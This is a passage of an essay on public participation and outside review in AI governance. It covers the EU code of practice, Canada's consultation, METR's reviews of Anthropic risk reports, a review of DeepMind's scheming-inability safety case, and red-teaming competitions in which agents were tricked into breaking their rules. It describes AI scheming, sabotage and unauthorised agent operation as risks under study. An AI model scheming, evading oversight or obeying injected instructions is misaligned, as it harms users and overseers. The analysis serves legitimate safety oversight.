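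None of this is evidence of manufactured doubt. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a delaying tactic, because those companies submit little evidence. But a company might cite little because it is describing its own products, and the researchers didn't look at whether anyone asked for delay.

### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues review earlier studies, which reached different conclusions about how much comments matter. The first studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Using more data, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others later found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents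 said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules complicates this. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text roughly two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Larkfield could therefore be cited throughout a final rule that adopted none of its advice. Conversely, Daniel Carpenter, who studies regulation, points out that a rule can match what one group wanted without that group having captured the agency.

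The AI dockets reached procedural closure at most, meaning the agency stopped taking comments and issued its response. Many of them produced no binding decision for commenters to accept or reject.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The stakes were higher for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but leaves the methods open. The code describes how to comply. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that companies can refuse to sign the code but must then show compliance another way, and that fines for breaking the law can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

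Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354, and the second drew 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The three drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the rules it explains took effect.

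Some participants thought the comments were improving the text. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage found the second draft more specific and coherent than the first, with less overreach and underreach, although the drafters were struggling with an "insane schedule". Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reported that the drafters had incorporated feedback on earlier versions and that the final code covered a wider range of risks.

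### Complaints from both sides

Participants did not have equal access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes special workshops where companies that build AI models met the chairs. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

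The investigators also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, to make checking for large-scale illegal discrimination optional. The third draft did so. The matching words are good evidence that the companies coordinated, but they don't prove that the request caused the change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* summarises the drafters' own reason, which was that a developer can't foresee every use of a general model, so the companies that build products with it should be responsible for discriminatory uses. The final code made a partial concession to the critics. It left fundamental rights off the list of risks that every developer must assess, but required developers to look for systemic risks beyond that list.

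The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the Commission's work on the code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

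Industry representatives thought the code was too strict and that they were being outvoted. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". After the third draft, industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

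Both complaints about the process can be accurate. Developers were a small minority of the participants, but they could talk to the drafters, while most others could only send questions. The Commission also wanted their signatures, because a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that treating signatures as the measure of success let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They add that a few leading US companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version near the end. Their article is an opinion piece, and Oueslati had campaigned for stricter rules on outside testing, but Meta did announce in February 2025,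 months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

### One safety rule through the drafts

Pressure from both sides affected the rule on outside testing. An introductory paragraph of the AI Act says only that developers should test their models "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The first draft of the code went further and proposed external assessment. Some respondents then asked for a stricter requirement, while others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary.

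In reply, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a developer to use outside assessors before release only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it looked in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the authorities. The drafters wrote that developers had feared the rule would become a system of prior approval, and that these changes should make clear it was not one.

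The third draft reversed the default by requiring developers to get an independent assessment before release unless the model qualified as "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, thought the draft's safeguards were much weaker overall but welcomed this change because developers would find it harder to exempt themselves. An industry paper in the Bundestag lobby register proposed that the drafters make clear that external assessment was voluntary, because the Act allows internal testing. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, added that lawmakers had already rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act.

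Supporters of the rule also had practical worries. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called the rule arguably the most contentious measure in the code. They asked why syringes and boilers need outside assessment if AI models don't. But they accepted that there were still few qualified assessors, and proposed exempting any developer that searched for four weeks without finding one.

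The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Neither industry, which wanted the requirement to be voluntary, nor campaigners, who wanted it to apply to every model, got the rule they sought.

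This leaves plenty to argue about. If the code covered Heron, Larkfield could argue that Heron is similarly safe to a coding assistant already on sale, much as it did to its testers. The exemption would depend partly on comparable benchmark scores, and the two testers might reply that none of the benchmarks included their split requests.

### After the code came out

Most of the large developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that companies outside the code will face more paperwork and closer scrutiny. The Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply with the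 AI Act. The signatories have set up a group, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

This was closure by negotiation, which the Commission and the board then made official by procedure. Nobody had established how much safer outside testing makes a model, but the companies now knew what the regulator expected. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, said the companies had won important concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the code.

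The code did not fully close the debate. In 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse some developers from recording energy use that the Act requires them to record. The Commission held that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position and answer the complaint about energy. The experts who wrote the safety chapter also wanted it reopened periodically. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended a review about every two years and many more staff for the AI Office.

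There is good evidence here of unequal influence, but not of manufactured doubt. The companies argued mainly about what the Act allowed, what compliance would cost, and whether enough qualified assessors existed. Their opponents largely agreed with them about the assessors, so on that point the companies were not obscuring an established finding. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the US letter also asked the EU to pause the AI Act. But openly asking for a pause because rules are burdensome does not create uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous.

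### Canada's thirty-day sprint

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy, and an expert task force had the same 30 days to write its advice. Critics thought the period was too short and the task force had too many members from industry. More than 160 people and organisations signed an open letter rejecting the process, as CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) reported.

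They also had reason to complain about the questions, since only three of the 26 concerned safety and public trust. The rest covered subjects such as research, talent and helping Canadian AI companies grow. Yet in a November poll of 1,687 Canadians, 60% wanted the government to be sceptical of AI and protect people from harm, and 40% wanted it to support AI for the sake of the economy. The poll was online and did not use a random sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. The government answered that it had also held roundtables and spoken to civil society organisations, researchers and labour representatives.

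The law professor Michael Geist reports that the consultation received 64,600 responses to its 26 questions. If that figure counts each answer separately, as the wording suggests, as few as 2,500 people could have responded. The pollster Alex Kohut thought the form's length and compulsory written answers would have put many people off, leaving mostly those who could fill it in during office hours.

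Officials used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify common themes in the responses. The government said this cut many months of work to weeks. It also used AI to analyse the 32 reports by its 28 experts, and then published a summary of what it had heard.

### The illusion of consensus

Geist put the same 32 reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with the government's summary. In the reports, experts warned that Canada was failing to turn good research into successful companies, and some blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions. The government's summary presented the goals as parallel priorities and included little about which should take precedence. Geist called the result an "illusion of consensus".

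The difference mattered most for safety. Nearly all the experts agreed that people must be able to trust AI, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to regulate quickly. Others feared that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms, and that Canada would be trying to control technology it doesn't own. According to Geist, the summary treated trust as a settled objective and left out most of this disagreement.

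One weakness of Geist's comparison is that it sets one AI summary against another. Geist also asked specifically for disagreements, while the government described its task as finding common themes, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. The complaint could still be right, because a summary of common themes can leave out important disagreements. Suppose a ministry receives 900 comments on outside testing of AI, of which 500 want testing before release and 400 want it only afterwards. A model looking for common themes could accurately report strong support for outside testing without telling the minister that commenters disagree about when it should happen.

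AI summaries of this kind can also lose a point that only one person makes. In Cumbria, one letter from an ecologist about peaty soil would have helped the ministry more than a thousand general worries about radiation. A summary that ranks points by how often they appear would probably leave that letter out. Human officials also miss things, especially with tens of thousands of answers to read, so it is better to compare an AI summary with what a tired team would have produced.

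Officials can measure how much a model misses. Tran and colleagues tested theirs against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found about 90% of the sentences containing citations but only 65% of the authors' affiliations. Judging what a comment argues is harder than finding a citation, so a ministry would need its own test, with people reading a random sample of the responses. Outsiders can also check a summary if they have the originals. Canada published the expert reports, so Geist could challenge the official account of them, but it did not publish the public's responses.

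AI may also have written some of those responses. Kohut warned that the process could become "a robot telling a robot what to do". A person who uses a chatbot to express a real worry in better English still has the worry, but officials would learn little from thousands of answers a chatbot made up to fill compulsory boxes.

### The rival consultation

Some of the critics responded by setting up their own "people's consultation", which took submissions from 21 January to 15 March 2026, nearly twice as long as the government had allowed. It suggested questions, such as how AI had affected people's lives, but participants could write about anything they thought important. The open letter announcing it listed harms including non-consensual deepfakes, threats to workers' rights and damage to mental health.

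A forum like this is good for collecting reports of harms that a questionnaire about economic growth would miss, but it measures public opinion poorly because people who distrust the government's plans are the most likely to take part. The government's own survey has a similar problem if most of its respondents worked in the industry. The polls are a better guide to public opinion than either.

Canada's official consultation ended on schedule, but the dispute over how far to regulate AI continued, and the critics did not accept that they had had a fair hearing. The short timetable, the choice of questions and the make-up of the task force are evidence of unequal influence. Nobody has shown that a participant manufactured doubt. If anything, the consultation's summary exaggerated how much people agreed. This may have been an accident of how officials used the software, since they also published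 the expert reports that revealed the exaggeration.

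## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI safety claims

Since 2025, a few outside groups have reviewed claims about whether a particular AI model is dangerous, a question none of these consultations asked. The longest series is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the first report, Anthropic wrote that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions and agreed, and both organizations revised their documents during the review. The 2026 reviews are a better test of whether outside scrutiny ends disputes, because METR disagreed with some of what it read.

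### Sixteen colleagues and one question

Anthropic's February 2026 report dealt partly with the danger that a model could take over AI research and might then improve its successors faster than people could check them. Anthropic claimed that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey could not support the claim.

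The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined in the survey as less than a 50% chance. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was zero. METR also wanted a larger sample, but even a thousand responses to this question could not have shown that the risk was very low.

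Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then wrote in the report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It explained that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. That may well be true. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer, the follow-up would not have caught it.

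The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI changes their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer.

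METR also objected to the argument itself. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that ruling out full automation of research by Opus 4.6 was enough to consider the risk low, because a model might still speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might be fast enough to cause the same dangers. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

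METR published its review in May 2026 and agreed that the risk was very low. But it said in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. That record of use is good evidence, but nobody could have had it when Anthropic released the model, so an outside reviewer judging the release that day would have had a much weaker case to go on.

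METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that reflected corrections it expected. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five staff members never directly answered the key question, and so should not have been counted among those who thought Opus 4.6 fell short. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. As a result, METR dropped one significant and one minor criticism but kept the rest. It recommended that future surveys use neutral wording and include an option for a chance below 1%.

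The two sides resolved their disagreement over the missing answer because both could check what the respondent had written and see that it was not a "no". METR could find the mistake only because Anthropic answered its questions. The larger disagreement, over whether a staff survey can show that a risk is very low, was not resolved this way. METR already accepted the conclusion for other reasons, so the two sides could move on without settling it.

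### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review but had not. Anthropic itself arranged reviews with METR. In a fairly light one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

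The other review, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, went much deeper. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, internal surveys and records of how much code people and AI were producing. It also held about 15 interviews, according to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

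Much of the dispute was about the number two. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the increase. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

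Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the unpublished version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

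Anthropic's public statement was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell those numbers apart, and a reader of the public version would probably have thought Anthropic was safely below 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

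METR published its two documents on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the following months. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

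One important piece of evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, if we treat the interval as a statement of probability and assume that the logarithm of the figure follows a bell curve. This index alone would not be enough if Anthropic's policy requires it to be more than 50% sure that it has crossed the line, but it might be if the policy is meant to give early warning. People who read the policy in these different ways would be disagreeing about the evidential threshold, like Ruth and Imran.

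Staff surveys counted for much less this time. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because employees feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company is moving 12 times as fast. METR also acknowledged that the index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

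### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

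Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

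METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal and that the report does not make the evidence transparent, Infobae reported. This reliance matters more than usual because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might therefore have read the same files and put the acceleration at 1.4.

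Anthropic's reason is plausible, since anyone who worries that AI research is moving too fast should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also protected Anthropic from competitors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both would lead the company to remove the same pages.

The redactions do not look like an attempt to manufacture doubt. Anthropic invited the review and let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted its own August report. thezvi thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to make in public. If so, the redactions may have left readers more doubtful than the full evidence would have, whatever Anthropic intended.

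Redaction had less effect on some of METR's other work with companies. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably helped, because a reviewer can describe how a company supervises its agents without explaining how it trains them, while an account of why research is speeding up is hard to separate from trade secrets.

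### Which disputes ended, and for whom

Anthropic and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They had looked at much of the same evidence, so their agreement may have resolved the question. People outside the two organisations can't tell, because they don't know what the evidence was. They know only that two well-informed parties agreed, one of which built the models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion about the speed of research somewhat more credible than if it had set out to find it.

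The dispute over the early-warning threshold ended differently. A few days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis, so the announcement settled the practical question. But Anthropic did not say in the filing whether the July models had already met the threshold, which METR had found plausible. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, although the first filing shows that Anthropic was already close to making it.

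The wider argument about how fast AI is improving continued. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report. From the public version and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. In late November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam relied mainly on data from OpenAI and Google about how AI performs inside those companies, explaining that Anthropic had not released comparably detailed data.

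Naam and METR disagree less than this suggests, since METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. The files METR saw may show whether Anthropic's researchers get a similar benefit on messier work. The review therefore brought Anthropic and METR closer together but gave sceptics little new evidence to examine. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff, with much more freedom to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described that arrangement as separate from the work behind the November report.

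### Six reviewers and a published argument

Reviewers with almost no access can still find serious problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review of a Google DeepMind safety case by six people. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which together came to roughly four months of one person's work. They worked from documents that DeepMind had published. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

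DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. The first main step in its argument was that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, which is some understanding of what it is and its circumstances. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, according to DeepMind's tests. If both steps are true, the conclusion follows whether or not the model's aims are good. Many people dispute how much tests of scheming can show, but the reviewers also found problems that would remain even if the tests were perfect.

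The team searched for defeaters, which are specific reasons that would undermine a step in a safety case if they held. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. Two members then went through every step of the argument, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's work. They attached each defeater to the steps it affected. The team also made its own list of ways a model could cause severe harm, to check whether DeepMind's list was complete, and built three counter-arguments from the most promising objections.

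Some of the gaps were in definitions. The safety case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers thought that, without a consensus in society, DeepMind had to choose a definition. For the review they used their own, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. DeepMind also had not made clear whether "the model" meant only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail.

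The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered harm from honest mistakes or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming, or how long it was supposed to stay valid. The model was supposed to be safe because it lacked certain abilities. One of these was situational awareness, which DeepMind would be working to improve because it makes a product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer held.

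The reviewers objected most strongly to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled from doing severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

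The CrowdStrike example is good evidence against DeepMind's claim, because a single mistake that ordinary controls failed to catch caused enormous harm. Knight Capital is weaker evidence, since its $460 million loss would not count as severe under the reviewers' own definition. Both incidents were accidents. They show that severe harm can happen without stealth, but DeepMind could reply that its safety case was about deliberate harm, which staff might be more likely to notice. A clearer statement of the safety case's scope would have shown whether DeepMind could make this argument.

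DeepMind described its evidence for the claim about employees as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph with an intuitive comparison and no worked examples. They still praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so clearly and for publishing its tests. A vaguer safety case would have been harder to criticise, so a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment might wrongly conclude from this review that it should be vague.

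| | METR on Anthropic's February report | METR on Anthropic's August report | The review of DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | The report, extra internal documents and written answers | A private version of the report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Published documents |
| What the developer removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Nothing to remove, since the material was already public |
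| What readers can check | The reasoning, but not the staff's answers | The conclusions and some of the data | The whole argument |

The DeepMind review resolved very little. It remained unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. Google had released newer models by the time the review came out. A DeepMind employee could probably have answered some of the open questions, such as who counts as internal, in an afternoon. Others would have needed more work, but the questions are now public. In November, by contrast, METR got plenty of answers but could not share them.

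The two kinds of access also expose different faults. Any careful reader could have noticed that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, but outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's public report that one of the 16 staff had never answered the question.

### Thousands of testers

These reviews depended on small groups of specialists, while public red teaming lets far more people test models. The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, after the White House announced that leading developers would take part. The organisers, who included Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence, reported that 2,244 people tested eight language models. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 challenges, such as getting a model to give false information or reveal a hidden number, and succeeded in about 15% of the conversations.

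The organisers could conclude that people outside the companies can find real failures quickly, since each participant had only 50 minutes at a computer. But the 15% figure does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, such as writing a letter, because participants were trying to cause failures and could spend their time on the challenges that looked easiest. A hospital therefore could not use it to estimate how often a chatbot would mislead its patients.

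An event like this can help a company repair its model, or it can help the public decide what a model should be allowed to do and whether the company has kept its promises. DEF CON was better suited to repairs, because the companies could study every conversation but participants had no say in what happened next. Other organisers have given participants more say in what counts as a failure. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked experts, including election officials, to judge five models' answers to voters' questions. The experts rated about half the answers inaccurate. The following month, an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined adversarial tests with discussion of how AI might be used in important areas of Black life.

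DEF CON's 2024 event came closer to giving participants a right of reply. Its 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for flaws that its documentation did not mention. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their reports, paid for the successful ones and decided what to change in the documentation. A participant who found a flaw could get an answer, which is the uptake that Longino asks for. The judges still represented the developer, and they were deciding what to write about the model, not whether to withdraw it.

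More recent competitions have produced stronger evidence about safety. In 2025, participants in one competition made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, for instance by revealing private data. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%, but attackers can try more than once. When the organisers turned successful attacks into a standard test, nearly all the agents broke their rules on most tasks within 100 tries. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to trick.

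That result comes close to settling a factual question. A developer could no longer plausibly say that agents of that generation resisted determined attackers, because other researchers could repeat the attacks. It did not settle whether anyone should release such agents. Breaking the rules once in 30 attempts may be acceptable for an agent that recommends films, but probably isn't for one with access to a hospital's records.

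Even a successful exercise has little effect if its results stay private. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. They also found weaknesses in the US government's guidance on testing AI, which they had used in the exercise. *Wired* revealed in August 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for the guidance, had not published the report on the exercise. Companies that followed the guidance in the meantime had no easy way to learn of the weaknesses.

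### Challenging an American release

Suppose Larkfield is an American company, and the hospital wants to object to Heron before it goes on sale on 1 March. The hospital can write to Larkfield, talk to journalists or publish its own tests if it can get access. But no law entitles it to a hearing, and Larkfield doesn't have to reply. KSL reported that the Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves on safety. Six companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* also mentions. The agreement is voluntary and gives the hospital no role in the evaluations.

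The government's own testing framework doesn't help the hospital much while its terms stay secret, because the hospital would not know whether officials had tested Heron or what result would have worried them. In Lawfare in October 2026, Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, meaning that the government can influence which models come out without formally licensing them. A formal licence normally comes with published criteria and a decision that somebody could appeal. Under an informal system, even Larkfield might have trouble finding out what it had to prove.

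Officials have good reason not to publish the tests, since developers could train their models to pass them. But a government can keep the questions secret and still say which models it tests, who makes the decision and how people can object. Even the people whose comments the Federal Communications Commission largely ignored in 2017 could read its proposal.

The clearest example is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. An open letter from cybersecurity leaders may have helped restore access, but officials and Anthropic settled the matter in private, so outsiders don't know whether the experts persuaded the government, whether Anthropic made enough concessions, or whether the next company would get the same treatment.

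Outsiders were more successful at getting information than at influencing releases. METR's November review made public an independent estimate of Anthropic's speed, and Anthropic disclosed to investors in its securities filings where it stood on its own threshold. Neither gave anyone a way to contest a particular deployment decision. The nonprofit that sued over the testing framework wanted documents about how the government tests models, and getting them would not by itself change whether any model stayed on sale.

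## Rules that help a forum reach an end

No American law now gives the hospital a hearing on Heron before the launch on 1 March. Even if a new law did, letting people participate would not be enough to settle the dispute. Earlier forums let participants argue about the wrong question, withhold results, or wait for everyone else to give up. Rules can prevent much of this, but most of them take time or money, and a party that wants delay can exploit some of them.

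### Sorting the questions first

The regulator could begin by listing the questions of fact, threshold and value separately, and asking each objector to say which kind they are raising. This would help it avoid ordering tests for a disagreement about values. Whether Larkfield's monitoring catches split requests is a question of fact, so it goes to testers. How many it can acceptably miss is a question of threshold, which testers can't decide for everyone else.

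In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in *Science* what people later called a science court. Advocates for each side would argue about factual claims and cross-examine one another in front of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would publish their view of the facts and leave the policy to politicians. A presidential advisory group planned a trial run in 1976, but the federal government never held one. Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers and power companies fighting over a high-voltage line, but they never agreed on its terms. The idea therefore has very little track record, and setting up such a court may be as contentious as the dispute itself.

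Critics also doubted that the judges could stick to facts, since anyone who rules that a danger is "established" has decided how much evidence is enough. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk takes this objection seriously in her 2021 book *Politics and Expertise*. Her version of the science court keeps the opposing experts but replaces the judges with a jury of citizens, who consider a specific policy question. Unlike Kantrowitz's scientists, citizens are entitled to decide how much evidence is enough. But they would have to follow a technical argument between two skilled advocates, and giving a weak case half the time can make it look respectable.

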